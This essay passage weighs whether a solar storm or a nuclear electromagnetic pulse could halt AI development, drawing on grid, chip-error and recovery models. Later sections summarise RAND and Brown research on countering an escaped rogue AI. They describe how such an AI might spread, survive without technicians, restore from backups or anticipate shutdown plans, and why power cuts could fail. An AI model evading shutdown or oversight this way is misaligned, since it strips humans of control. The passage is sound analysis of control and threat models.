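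Verma and colleagues used the same approach for Virginia, a hub of the data-centre industry. They estimate that 339,000 people would be at risk of losing power in a 100-year storm and 535,000 in a 250-year storm, roughly 4% and 6% of the state's population. Up to 12,000 businesses would also be at risk, and the economic loss would be $146 million to $231 million a day. These estimates also count only overheated transformers and leave out voltage collapse and cascading failures.

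There are also reasons to think that these models exaggerate the damage to transformers. The 250-year storm in the national model has every site reach its own peak at the same moment, which no real storm would do. Both models also build their failure estimates around NERC's 75 amperes, even though NERC meant that number only as a trigger for further study. In the Virginia model, the chance that a transformer fails is

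P = Φ( ln(I/m) / σ ),

where I is the GIC per phase, m is the current at which half of such transformers would fail, σ sets how gradually the risk rises, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The value of m ranges from 45 amperes for some old transformers to 125 for some new ones.

If m is 125 amperes and σ is in the middle of its range, a new transformer would have a 12% chance of failure at the 80 amperes in the worked example and a 74% chance at 160. On a curve like this, doubling a storm could take a transformer from probably safe to probably ruined, which answers Roodman's doubt about whether doubling could make such a difference. But the modellers assumed the curve rather than fitting it to the failures of real Virginian transformers, and if m were 300 amperes, even 160 would do little harm.

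The May 2024 storm provides a rough check on Verma and colleagues' model. Using that storm's fields, the model estimates that 323,000 Virginians would be at risk of losing power and that losses would be $121 million to $153 million a day. Transformer burnouts on that scale would have been hard to miss. Precautions by grid operators may explain part of the gap between the model's estimate and what happened, but the model probably also overestimates how fragile transformers are.

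Oughton and colleagues tested the national model more directly by comparing its calculated GICs with measurements that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power company, took in the same storm. The results were mixed, with a correlation of 0.70 at the best site and 0.02 at the worst. On another measure, where 1 is a perfect prediction and anything below 0 is worse than always guessing the average, the sites ranged from 0.48 to −15.86. The model did best on slow variations, which matter most for heating.

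An earlier study, which Oughton published with other colleagues in 2017, gives much larger numbers because it started by assuming blackouts. It considered four sizes of blackout, covering 8% to 66% of the US population, and calculated that they would cost between $6.2 billion and $41.5 billion a day. These figures show how costly a wide blackout would be, but they aren't evidence that one is likely.

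| Estimate | People without power | Share of US population | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-year storm, 2026 model | 3.5 million | about 1% | Calculated transformer overheating |
| 250-year storm, 2026 model | 5.1 million | about 1.5% | Calculated transformer overheating |
| Smallest 2017 scenario | about 26 million | 8% | Assumed blackout area |
| Kappenman's worst case | 130 million | about 40% | Proprietary model |
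| Largest 2017 scenario | about 215 million | 66% | Assumed blackout area |

The widest blackouts and the longest ones would probably have different causes. Voltage collapse could cut off tens of millions of people, but operators could usually restore power within days. Burned-out transformers could leave some places without full power for months, but on the 2026 estimates they would affect a small share of the country. To halt AI development by cutting off the power, a storm would need to cause a blackout that is both very wide and very long, which happens only in Kappenman's worst case.

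### How grid operators can defend themselves

Once a spacecraft has measured an approaching CME, operators usually have less than an hour before it arrives. In that time they can bring more reactive power into service and reduce the load on important transformers. With several hours' notice, they could also postpone maintenance and return idle equipment to service. JASON thought spacecraft closer to the Sun could give 5 to 10 hours' warning. Microsoft Research's *Forecasting space weather risks on power grids* (2026) describes a machine-learning system that, according to the company, predicts 30 to 60 minutes before a storm arrives where damage is likely.

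Grid operators can also reroute the current by switching off selected lines. New Zealand's grid operator did this in May 2024, following a plan developed with researchers. Measurements and modelling indicate that it reduced the GICs in transformers without cutting off customers' power. A separate study estimated that a severe storm could cost New Zealand up to NZ$3.58 billion, assuming a three-day national blackout and three more days of recovery. It found that measures of this kind could save up to 330 times their cost.

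Switching the wrong lines can make things worse, because the blocked current takes other paths. Verma and colleagues tested a drastic version in which operators black out a small part of the grid for six hours to protect its transformers. They compared three ways of choosing the area. One increased the estimated losses in 10 of 12 storms. Another reduced them in all nine artificial storms but increased them in all three real ones. The third reduced them in all 12, but the researchers had used the three real storms to choose the area, so this method still needs testing on storms it wasn't fitted to.

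A more permanent defence is to block the current with capacitors, which let alternating current through but stop direct current. A capacitor between a transformer and the ground, or in the line itself, can keep GICs out. Hydro-Québec installed both kinds after 1989 and adjusted its relays. Finland also has strong GICs, but it has avoided serious trouble by using specially designed transformers. JASON judged that US companies could protect their grid quickly if someone decided they should.

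The cheapest way to protect a transformer is to switch it off. Relays that disconnect it before it overheats may black out a region, but they leave the equipment in working order. Roodman suggests that Quebec's grid recovered so quickly partly because it shut down so easily. JASON recommended that the United States put protecting transformers ahead of avoiding temporary blackouts, which would mean accepting more short power cuts to prevent long ones.

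## What reaches data centres and chips

A solar storm could flip bits in a data centre's chips, cut off its electricity or break its links to other continents. It does not burn out computers directly, because the voltages that threaten a power grid build up over long lines, and the wiring inside a computer is far too short.

### Why the chips don't burn

The strongest geoelectric field that Oughton and colleagues expect in a 250-year storm is 32 volts per kilometre, or 0.032 volts per metre. Across a circuit board 10 centimetres long, that comes to

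0.032 V/m × 0.1 m = 0.0032 V,

or about 3 millivolts. Computer chips run on roughly 1 volt, about 300 times as much.

Even 3 millivolts is an overestimate, because it is the voltage between two points in the ground, and a circuit board isn't connected to the ground at each end as a power line is. A better estimate multiplies the area of a loop of wire by the rate at which the magnetic field through it changes. In the storm of August 1972, the field over Alberta changed by 2,200 nT per minute, or about 37 nT per second. In a loop 10 centimetres square, that produces less than half a billionth of a volt. A loop around a hectare of data centre would pick up only about 0.4 millivolts.

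*The Carrington Event*, an essay subtitled "not something to worry about", makes the same point with a mobile phone. Turning a phone over reverses the Earth's magnetic field as the phone experiences it. If this takes a second, the field through the phone changes by about 100,000 nT, which is roughly 2,700 times as fast as the change over Alberta, and the phone keeps working. The essay also suggests how the myth spread. NASA once warned of a storm "disabling everything that plugs into a wall socket", but in context this meant only that the sockets would have no power. (A nuclear explosion high above the ground is different, because part of its pulse is fast enough to damage small electronics.)

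### Particles that flip bits

The Sun's energetic particles can reach a chip through the air rather than through wires. *Development of space weather reasonable worst‐case scenarios* (Hapgood, Angling and colleagues, 2021) describes how a fast proton hits the nucleus of an oxygen or nitrogen atom high in the atmosphere and produces a shower of other particles, including neutrons. The shower is densest about 18 km up and thins out below that. About once a year, the Sun emits protons energetic enough for some of the shower to reach the ground.

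When one of these neutrons hits an atom in a chip, it can release enough electric charge to turn a stored 0 into a 1, or the reverse. Engineers call this a single-event upset. It corrupts the stored data but usually doesn't damage the hardware.

On 11 November 2025, radiation doubled within 10 minutes at Lerwick in Shetland but rose by only 10% over an hour at Guildford in southern England, according to AlphaGalileo's *Surrey to deliver most detailed analysis of space weather radiation storm*. Hands, Bélanger-Champagne and colleagues report that neutron levels in Antarctica rose by up to about 175%. *Observations of GLE 77 from the Ground, On Aircraft and Balloons* (Baird, Clewer and colleagues, 2026) describes the event as the strongest of its kind in nearly 25 years, whereas *Continued activity of the 25th cycle* ranks it behind one in January 2005. The ranking may depend on where the detectors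 were, because the 2005 event was about ten times weaker in the northern hemisphere than in Antarctica.

The radiation increase in November 2025 was only about 2% of the one on 23 February 1956, according to the University of Surrey's *World-first UK space weather probes capture biggest solar radiation spike* (2025). In 1956, neutron levels at Leeds in England rose to nearly 50 times normal within 15 minutes, and some observers elsewhere switched off their detectors because they thought the equipment had broken.

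Dyer (2018) and three colleagues calculated how many particles reached different heights in 1956 and what these would do to an older type of memory chip. The number of flips per hour is

F × σ × N,

where F is the number of neutrons and protons that cross each square centimetre in an hour, σ is the chip's sensitivity per bit, and N is the number of bits. Near the poles at sea level, F was about 2,900. With their σ of 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cm² and the 8 billion bits in a gigabyte, this gives about one flip an hour. The sea-level rows below come from the same calculation.

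| Event and place | Bit flips per hour per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| November 2025, 40,000 feet (University of Surrey estimate) | up to about 60 |
| February 1956, 40,000 feet near the pole (Dyer) | 2,520 |
| February 1956, sea level near the pole | 1.1 |
| February 1956, sea level at London's latitude | 0.2 |

Most data centres are far from the poles, but a severe geomagnetic storm weakens the magnetic shielding at lower latitudes, so it is safer to assume the polar rate everywhere.

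At one flip an hour in each gigabyte, a data centre with 100,000 AI chips and 100 gigabytes of memory per chip would have about 10 million flips an hour. Error-correcting memory would repair nearly all of them. A common design stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data. When one bit flips, the memory uses the check bits to find it and change it back. If two bits in the same group flip, the memory can detect the error but can't repair it.

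If 10 million flips are spread at random over 1.25 million billion groups, the chance of any group getting two in an hour is only about 4%. Some chips of that generation were ten times as sensitive as the one in the calculation. They would have ten times as many flips and a hundred times as many double errors, or about four an hour across the data centre. The real number could be higher, because one particle can also flip several neighbouring bits.

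Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, points out that error-correcting memory does not protect against upsets inside the processor, such as in the registers that hold numbers during a calculation. Some errors would therefore get through. A few might crash a training run, and others might put a wrong number into the model without anyone noticing at first.

Neither a crash nor a silent error would be a disaster, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training. In a group of many thousands of chips, something often breaks even in quiet space weather, so developers need to be able to resume from the last saved copy. If they save one every hour, a crash loses them at most about an hour of computing plus the time it takes to restart. If they discover a silent error later, they can go back to a copy from before the storm.

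Particles can also destroy components, including the power transistors that switch large currents in equipment such as power supplies. Dyer and his colleagues estimate that a repeat of the 1956 event would burn out up to 0.35% of power transistors of vulnerable types on the ground at high latitudes, if these were running at their full rated voltage. Designers can reduce the risk by running them at a lower voltage. Stronger events would destroy more. Dyer and his colleagues expect an event four times as strong as the one in 1956 about every 150 years, and one 30 times as strong, like the event of 774, about every 1,200 years. An event as strong as the one in 774 might leave a data centre with many power supplies to replace, but these are much easier to make than AI chips.

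A solar storm can badly disrupt power grids without bringing many of the particles that cause errors in computer memory. The 1859 storm left no clear trace of particles in ice or tree rings, probably because its flare was near the middle of the Sun's disc. A flare there is well placed to send a CME at the Earth, but the worst particle events usually start closer to the Sun's western edge. Hapgood and colleagues worry about bit flips on the ground mainly in safety-critical systems, such as nuclear power stations and railways, where a single wrong number could hurt someone before anyone could restart the computer.

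### The Airbus recall

In November 2025 Airbus recalled about 6,000 aircraft and warned that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt the data in their flight controls. A month earlier, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark had pitched nose-down for four or five seconds at 35,000 feet and lost about 100 feet. Twenty-two people suffered minor injuries. Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator and ruled out everything except a bit flip, according to *Single Event Upset*, an account from SIDC, a Belgian space-weather centre.

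The Sun probably did not cause the incident. SIDC found that no burst of solar protons was under way that day, 30 October, and the storm of 11 November came 12 days later. Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025) quotes University of Surrey researchers who found that radiation at the aircraft's height would have been normal. If a particle was responsible, it was more likely one of the cosmic rays that constantly arrive from outside the solar system.

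Airlines fixed most of the aircraft by going back to an earlier version of the software. Daniels, an engineer who has written software for aircraft, suspects that the new version included a function that the other flight computers did not cross-check. This is a guess, since he wrote in May 2026, before US investigators had finished their work. If Airbus is right about the bit flip, the particle did no lasting damage to the computer, and better software could have prevented the dive.

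### Backup power and fuel

A storm is much more likely to stop a data centre by cutting off its electricity. When the grid fails, batteries immediately supply power until diesel generators start. Davis (2024), in *Why didn’t data center operators notice the 2024 solar storms?*, reports that most data centres store enough fuel for at least 12 hours at full load, and that more cautious operators store enough for several days. Davis works for the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres. Most sites run well below full load, so their fuel should last longer. At half load, a 12-hour supply might last about a day.

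The batteries are usually part of a system that converts the incoming power to direct current and back, which removes some of the harmonics that saturated transformers put on the grid. If the incoming power is too poor for the system to correct, the site switches to its generators even though the grid is still working.

After the solar storms of May and October 2024, Uptime interviewed data centre operators and searched press reports, and found no evidence of disruption. Davis credits the grid companies' preparations, the data centres' backup power and a good deal of luck. Because the grid kept working, we can infer little about how backup power would cope with a Carrington-sized storm.

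Ordinary disasters have tested data centres more severely. Floods in Texas in 2025 forced data centres onto diesel generators and stopped repair crews from reaching them, according to Fortune (2026). The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 covered a much larger area, but most customers had power again by the next morning. A site with a day's fuel could have kept running throughout without a delivery.

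After a few days, a data centre running on diesel needs tankers, drivers and a depot that can still pump fuel. Davis warns that in a widespread blackout there might not be enough diesel, or enough tankers to deliver it. Increment's *Earth, wind, and solar fire* (2021) describes a 2016 US government exercise based on a storm like the one in 1859. The exercise assumed that the worst problems in cities would start on the eighth day, because many places with generators keep only about a week's fuel. A government that had to ration diesel would probably put water pumps and hospitals ahead of training a new AI model.

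Some data centres have their own power plants, which often burn natural gas. These data centres could run through a long grid failure as long as gas kept arriving, but the gas supply network also needs working equipment and staff.

AI development could stop well before the backup power ran out. Davis suggests that operators plan to shut down less important work in a blackout to make their fuel last longer. A training run is an obvious candidate, because it uses a lot of power and can resume from a saved copy.

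### Idle is not destroyed

A data centre that loses power stops running, but nearly everything in it survives. The chips still work, and the disks keep the model weights without electricity. When the power returns, engineers have to check the cooling, replace whatever failed in the shutdown and restart the machines. If the local grid stays down for months, the company can move its chips somewhere that has power. If the chips are destroyed, the company has to wait for a factory to make new ones.

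If a blackout idled 30% of the world's AI chips for one month, the world would lose 0.3 months' worth of its AI computing, or about nine days, and then have all its chips back. If the same 30% were destroyed and replaced at a steady rate over two years, the loss would be 0.3 × 24 / 2 = 3.6 months' worth, twelve times as much. These figures are only illustrative, but with them a blackout would have to last a year to cause the same loss as destroying the chips. How much a storm would delay AI therefore depends heavily on how long the power stays off.

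A sudden loss of power can do some damage, especially if the batteries or generators fail. But data centres have backup power partly so that operators have time for an orderly shutdown. A storm that idled every data centre in a region would probably destroy no more than a small share of their chips.

### Undersea cables

Undersea cables carry data between continents as light in glass fibres, which don't conduct electricity. But the light fades over long distances, so the longest cables have devices called repeaters that boost it at regular intervals. A copper conductor inside the cable carries power to the repeaters from the shore. This conductor can be thousands of kilometres long, and a geomagnetic storm can drive a current through it.

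In 2021 the computer scientist Sangeetha Abdu Jyothi argued that an extreme solar storm could damage these cables and cause internet outages lasting months. She thought undersea cables were at greater risk than land cables, and that the United States was more likely than Asia to lose its connections.

How serious this is depends on the average electric field along the whole route. Peaks such as 32 volts per kilometre are for small areas of poorly conducting rock, and seawater conducts far better. To illustrate with round numbers, a field averaging 0.1 volts per kilometre along a 6,000 km cable would add 600 volts. Power supplies for transoceanic cables normally provide several thousand volts, so they might well be able to compensate. An average of 1 volt per kilometre would add 6,000 volts, a much more serious threat.

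Undersea cables break often in normal times. Ryan Wopschall of the International Cable Protection Committee told Increment that ships repair them all over the world every year, and that data takes other routes in the meantime, though sometimes more slowly. Losing many cables at once would be harder to recover from, because data would have fewer other routes and the ships would have to repair the cables in turn. Increment suggests that the internet might split into regional pieces for a time.

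This would hurt AI companies with customers overseas, but it would not stop them training models. The chips in a data centre exchange data over short links inside the site, so a company could continue a training run without a connection to other continents. Researchers would find it harder to work with colleagues abroad. Each region would still have its computers and any copies of the model weights stored there.

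### Would it end the AI industry, or do nothing?

*How Space Weather Could Bust The AI Boom*, an opinion piece in the trade publication SpaceNews, argues that data centres can't tolerate even brief outages, that an interruption can damage hardware or destroy data, and that backup power can't last through a long blackout. It adds that AI could make the grid itself more fragile, because a training run's demand can change by hundreds of megawatts in an instant. Its author, McIntosh, is a former deputy director of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, according to Engadget's *Not all tech survives solar storms, here's what's most at risk*.

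He is right that backup power would run out. His point about brief outages is weaker because, as he partly acknowledges, data centres have batteries and generators to prevent them. His article mainly calls for better forecasts and doesn't claim that a storm would permanently end the industry. A blackout could do that only if it covered most of the places with large data centres and lasted long enough to ruin the companies that own them. Some heavily indebted companies might fail after a few months without income, but their chips would survive, and other companies could buy and use them.

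*The Carrington Event*, by contrast, understates the danger. It correctly says that a storm can't directly harm a phone or a computer, and that the real danger is to large transformers. But it argues that this danger is small because automatic switches can disconnect a transformer before it burns out, and because grid operators and solar forecasters are also watching. It says all of these safeguards would have to fail before a storm caused serious trouble.

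Davis writes that the 2003 storm permanently damaged more than a dozen high-voltage transformers in South Africa, even though the country already had forecasts and protective equipment. The essay also treats a one-day blackout as trivial. That would be true for a data centre with two days' fuel, but probably not for one whose generators failed to start. If a storm ruined the transformers that supplied a data centre, it might have to run at reduced power or stand idle for months, even though all its AI chips still worked.

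## A nuclear pulse as an artificial substitute

Nobody can cause a solar storm, and the usual candidate for a substitute is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), which a nuclear explosion high above the ground produces. Like a solar storm, it can disturb power lines over a very wide area. But only one part of the pulse behaves like a solar storm, and that part would not burn out computers.

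### The three components

Physicists divide the pulse into three components, E1, E2 and E3. E1 comes first and is extremely fast and intense. E2 has effects similar to those of lightning. E3 is slower, lasts longer and interacts with the Earth's magnetic field.

E3 drives slow currents through power lines and into transformers, as a geomagnetic storm does. These currents may be stronger than a storm's, but E3 fades within minutes, while a storm can last for hours or days, so transformers have less time to overheat. Like a solar storm, E3 can't burn out a chip directly.

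E1 has no counterpart in a solar storm. It changes so quickly that it can produce a damaging voltage even in a short piece of wire. It might force a computer to restart, or it might destroy some of the computer's components.

The comparison to a Carrington event therefore applies to E3, which could leave a data centre with working chips but no grid power. Destroying the chips themselves would require E1, and past solar storms provide no evidence about how well that would work.

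### The 1962 test

The best-known evidence comes from Starfish Prime, a nuclear test that the United States carried out high above the Pacific in 1962. *What you need to know about EMP weapons* (2025), an online forum discussion, quotes Wikipedia's account of the effects in Hawaii, about 900 miles away. The pulse knocked out about 300 streetlights, set off burglar alarms and damaged a microwave link, which cut off telephone calls between Kauai and the other islands. The pulse was so much larger than expected that many instruments went off their scales. The Telegraph's *The doomsday weapon Putin could use to cripple the West* (2025) also says the results surprised scientists.

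The test showed that a pulse can damage electrical equipment from a great distance, but not what it would do to a modern data centre. Joshua Keating's Vox article *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) suggests that the effects today would be much more dramatic because people depend far more on electronics. That is probably true of society as a whole, but AI chips wouldn't necessarily burn out. Many modern devices have protection against static electricity, which also helps against E1, and the chips are inside large buildings that would block some of the pulse.

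### A last resort against an escaped AI

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, has written the most serious assessment of a pulse as a weapon against AI. He told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work or would create as many problems as they solved. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), he tries to answer those questions for three such options.

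Vermeer's aim is to stop an AI that is already out of control, not to stop people from developing one. He assumes the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and that someone has established that it is an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and the US government. He also supposes it might be able to survive without humans to maintain it.

He considers only options that could work worldwide and that the United States could conceivably carry out alone at short notice. These are a nuclear pulse, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI programs to fight the rogue one. He excludes cutting the power to particular data centres as too local, and attacking power or computing facilities with ordinary weapons because this would be hard to carry out on a global scale.

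His plan relies on E1 to destroy the electronics that the AI runs on. He treats E3, the part of the pulse that most resembles a solar storm, mainly as a source of terrible collateral damage, though he suggests that later studies might consider using it to cut off the AI's electricity.

Vermeer calls his analysis preliminary. His account of the pulse relies heavily on a 2010 report on E1 from Metatech, the consultancy that also published Kappenman's worst case for the US grid. JASON's objections to Kappenman's analysis don't necessarily apply to the E1 report, but evidence from outside Metatech would still be useful.

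### Four assumptions

Vermeer argues that a nuclear pulse would be a viable option, even against such an AI, only if four assumptions were all true.

The first is that the pulse would damage or disrupt enough equipment. Vermeer considers this highly uncertain and sees no practical way to find out without setting off a real pulse. The damage would depend on each device's design, whether it was switched on, which wires were connected to it, which way they ran, and the building around it. Metal siding without windows would cut the strength of the pulse inside to about a tenth. Masonry and concrete would block less, but still a significant amount. The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the electricity industry, found that buildings and surge protectors could limit the damage even in strong fields.

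Vermeer suggests that the materials and design of large computing facilities may shield them especially well. He thinks a pulse might work better against the power grid, which could cut off the AI's electricity even if its chips survived. The pulse would then have the same weakness as a solar storm, because it would idle the chips without destroying them.

Second, the United States would need enough weapons and the means to deliver them. Vermeer writes that a worldwide effect would probably take hundreds of detonations. His own example uses about 150, but it assumes that the pulses need to cover only a tenth of the world's land. At the same rate, covering all of it would take about 1,500, close to the 1,550 deployed strategic warheads that the New START treaty allowed the United States. He estimates that covering the contiguous United States alone would take 50 to 100.

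Fewer would be needed if a weaker pulse were enough, but nobody knows whether it would be. Covering only a tenth of the land would also leave the other nine tenths uncovered, and the AI might have copied itself almost anywhere.

The third assumption is that the attack would pass Vermeer's test, by weakening the AI's ability to threaten people more than it weakened people's ability to fight back. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, it might recover while people were still without the electricity, computers and telephones they needed to defend themselves.

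This assumption is especially hard to satisfy for the kind of AI Vermeer has in mind. An AI that depended on human technicians might stop working once the power stations and communications failed. An AI that could survive without technicians would be much more dangerous, which would give people a stronger reason to attack it, but it would also have a better chance of recovering from the pulse.

Finally, other nuclear powers would have to refrain from a massive counterattack, even though the United States would be using nuclear weapons to cripple their infrastructure. Vermeer warns that this would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike unless the United States communicated with them and credibly signaled its intentions. Even US partners with nuclear weapons might respond in kind, so the attempt to stop AI could start a nuclear war.

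Warning other governments might reduce this danger, but it would take time, and a pulse is on Vermeer's list partly because the United States could conceivably use it quickly and alone. An AI that had spread through those governments' networks might also learn of the warning and prepare.

The four assumptions are harder to satisfy together than separately. More detonations would shut down more of the AI's computers and so make it more likely that the pulse disabled the AI, but they would also harm more people and alarm more governments.

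### Vermeer's verdict and the reaction

Vermeer concludes that a nuclear pulse "may not be a viable technical option". He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold, especially if the attack had to work worldwide. If people could identify specific targets, he expects other responses would probably be better, such as cutting power to a group of data centres or a region. He would keep a pulse only as an absolute last resort.

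He has little confidence in the other two options either. Shutting down the internet would be very difficult, and at best it would contain the AI without destroying it. He thinks specialised AI programs are more likely to work, but they are speculative and people might lose control of them too. Once a hostile AI has spread around the world, he told Vox, "we have only bad options left to us." He recommends planning with other countries before a crisis and, above all, preventing one. He thinks AI is unlikely to cause human extinction, but that a loss of control is likely enough to prepare for.

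Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, is among the people most worried about superintelligence, but he broadly agreed with this analysis, which finds a nuclear pulse a very poor way to fight it. He told Vox that he was "heartened" to see people in national security taking up the problem, though he was even more sceptical about using one AI to control another.

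Keating also notes in the Vox article that all three options assume people still control their governments and armed forces. An AI capable of threatening humanity might have interfered with both, and it would probably know what people were likely to try.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises at RAND that offer some evidence about how officials might respond. Vermeer was one of the researchers. Four groups of officials, former officials and analysts advised an imaginary US president during a huge cyberattack. At first they didn't know who was responsible. A week later in the story, they learned that AI programs outside anyone's control were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

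The players wanted ways to shut down particular systems and doubted that the United States could shut everything down. They also said that an effective response to a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. A U.S. nuclear pulse that crippled China's power grid would make that cooperation almost impossible. The exercises can't show what a real government would do, but a worldwide pulse fits badly with the response these players wanted.

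Cutting the power to selected data centres would be far less destructive. However, in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that US authorities could not lawfully do this fast enough in an emergency. Officials might struggle to find the computers running the AI, and the courts could delay them. Backup power could also keep the AI running, as it kept data centres running when they lost their grid connections in two recent events. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI on computers that officials could identify. Better laws and planning could solve some of these problems, but would do little about the worst dangers of a nuclear pulse.

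### Why the case is weaker for slowing research

Vermeer's work offers little support for using a nuclear pulse to slow AI development. He considers a pulse partly because a rogue AI might be running in too many places to find, whereas companies developing advanced AI mostly use large data centres, whose owners governments can identify. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down AI systems is technically fairly straightforward if they are confined to data centres. But if copies had spread to ordinary people's computers, finding them all might be impossible.

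Slowing research could take a smaller attack than stopping a rogue AI, which might recover from a single surviving copy. Research could slow down even if much of the world's computing survived, so a pulse would not have to cover the whole planet. Vermeer assumes that there would be enough weapons for a small number of known sites, but he thinks other responses would probably be better when people can identify specific targets. A government with authority over a data centre can order it to close, and without an emergency it could spend months passing a law to do so. Even strikes with ordinary weapons, though dangerous, would not black out whole countries.

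It is also much harder to argue that the benefit would outweigh the harm if companies are still developing the AI. In Vermeer's scenario, people already face an imminent catastrophe, and a successful attack might end it. During development, the catastrophe is a prediction that many people reject. The harm from the pulse would begin at once, and even a successful attack would only delay the AI's development.

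The danger of nuclear retaliation would also be greater. In an emergency that threatened everyone, other governments might conceivably accept that the United States was trying to save them. If the only purpose was to slow their AI research, they would have little reason to believe this and would see a rival using nuclear weapons to destroy their infrastructure and protect itself from a technology it feared.

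Only a few governments have the weapons to attempt this. Any of them could restrict AI development at home without a nuclear explosion, so a pulse would mainly be useful against other countries. The United States and China, which are among the countries with the most advanced AI, could both retaliate with nuclear weapons.

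## How long the loss of computing would delay AI

If a disaster destroyed 90% of the world's AI chips but spared the factories that make them, the world could have as many chips as before in about eight months. If it also destroyed 90% of the capacity to make chips, AI would end up about two and a half years behind. Both figures come from a simple model based only on how fast the world's stock of AI chips is growing and how much of it the disaster destroys.

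### How fast the stock grows

AI chips differ greatly in speed, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, counts them in H100-equivalents. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and a chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. The count uses rated speeds, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, and real performance can differ.

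By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps only 12 to 16 million of these were running, because data centres take time to install new chips. The stock roughly tripled during 2025.

Growth has probably slowed a little since then. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The doubling time T is therefore

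T = 12 × log 2 / log 2.5 ≈ 9 months.

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated 7 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 6 to 8. That estimate covered the period from 2022, so it included the surge of 2023, when sales were growing roughly sixfold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant.

Nine months is the doubling time of sales, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate. When sales grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, chips sold in the last two years make up 84% of all the computing power ever sold, so the model can ignore old chips that wear out.

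### If the chip factories survive

Let S be the stock just before the disaster and f the share that the disaster destroys. Without a disaster, the stock would reach S × 2^(t/T) after a time t, so the factories would have added S × (2^(t/T) − 1). If they still add that much, the stock after the disaster is

S × (2^(t/T) − f).

This equals the old stock S when 2^(t/T) = 1 + f, or t = T × log₂(1 + f). For a 90% loss, that is 9 × log₂(1.9), or 8.3 months. Even a total loss would take only nine months to replace, because at this rate of growth the factories will make as much computing power in the next nine months as in their whole history so far.

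Regaining the old stock is not the same as catching up, because without the disaster the stock would have kept growing. A better measure of the delay is the lag, meaning how much earlier the world would have had the same stock if nothing had happened. It works out as

lag = T × log₂( 1 / (1 − f × 2^(−t/T)) ).

After a 90% loss, the lag starts at 30 months. It falls to about 6 months after one year, 2 months after two years, and less than a month after three. The destroyed chips matter less over time because the factories make so many more.

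The recent past gives an idea of what a 90% loss would mean. At the end of 2025 it would have left the equivalent of about 2 million H100s, and Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates add up to 2 million by early 2024. So the loss would have put AI hardware back by a little under two years, to a time when GPT-4 was already in use. (The formula gives 23 months if T is 7, which was about right for that period.)

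### If chip production collapses too

A disaster that destroyed chips in many countries would probably also damage the factories that make them, or the industries that supply those factories. Suppose the capacity to make chips falls by the same share f as the stock, and then grows again at the old rate. The stock is then (1 − f) × S × 2^(t/T), and the lag is

T × log₂( 1 / (1 − f) ).

This lag does not shrink, because production never returns to its old path. Each time both the stock and production are halved, the lag grows by one doubling time. A 90% loss is about 3.3 halvings, so the lag is 30 months.

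| Share destroyed | Months to regain the old stock, factories intact | Lag after two years, factories intact (months) | Permanent lag if production falls by the same share (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.4 | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 5.3 | 1.1 | 9 |
| 90% | 8.3 | 2.0 | 30 |
| 99% | 8.9 | 2.2 | 60 |

A ten-year delay would take about 13 halvings of both the stock of chips and the capacity to make more, leaving one ten-thousandth of each. A 30-year delay would take 40 halvings, leaving less than a trillionth of the stock, which is far less than one chip.

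Even enormous destruction would delay AI by decades only if industry regrew more slowly than it grew before. If a disaster cut both the stock of computing and its production by 90%, and production then doubled only every two years, the world would need about 4.3 years to regain its old stock. If production doubled every five years, the world would need about 6.2 years after a 90% loss of both, or about 20 years after a 99% loss.

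Growth that slow would mean that much more than the chip industry had failed. Chip factories need steady electricity, very pure materials, spare parts from abroad and customers with money to spend. If these were still available, companies would have a strong reason to rebuild quickly, since AI chips would be scarce and expensive. A long delay would therefore require a general collapse of industry, which would also stop much of what keeps people alive.

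### What the model leaves out

If every chip factory in the world stood idle but undamaged for six months and then resumed where it had left off, the industry would stay six months behind. A solar storm would destroy few chips but could cut power to factories as well as data centres. The industry's lag would then depend mostly on how long the blackout lasted and how much of the world's chip production it stopped.

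The eight-month recovery assumes that data centres have the buildings, cooling and electricity to use each chip soon after the factory delivers it. A disaster that destroyed those too could leave new chips unused in warehouses.

Surviving chips could, however, move to different work. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The rest went to other companies and to uses such as choosing what people see on social media. If a disaster destroyed half of all chips, those five could in principle buy or rent enough of the surviving chips to carry on as before, leaving less for everyone else.

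Even a tenth of the stock is a lot of computing power. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists took about 5 × 10^26 operations. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations per second at a precision commonly used for training, and a big run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 2 million H100s could repeat the whole run in

5 × 10^26 / (2,000,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 625,000 seconds,

or about a week. In reality the surviving chips would be in many different places, and a training run needs them close together. But 100,000 of them in one place could do it in less than five months. Newer runs may be much larger, since developers often don't publish their size.

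Funding is harder to predict. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world GDP. A disaster that caused a deep recession could cut this spending sharply, although governments might pay to rebuild if they considered AI important to national security.

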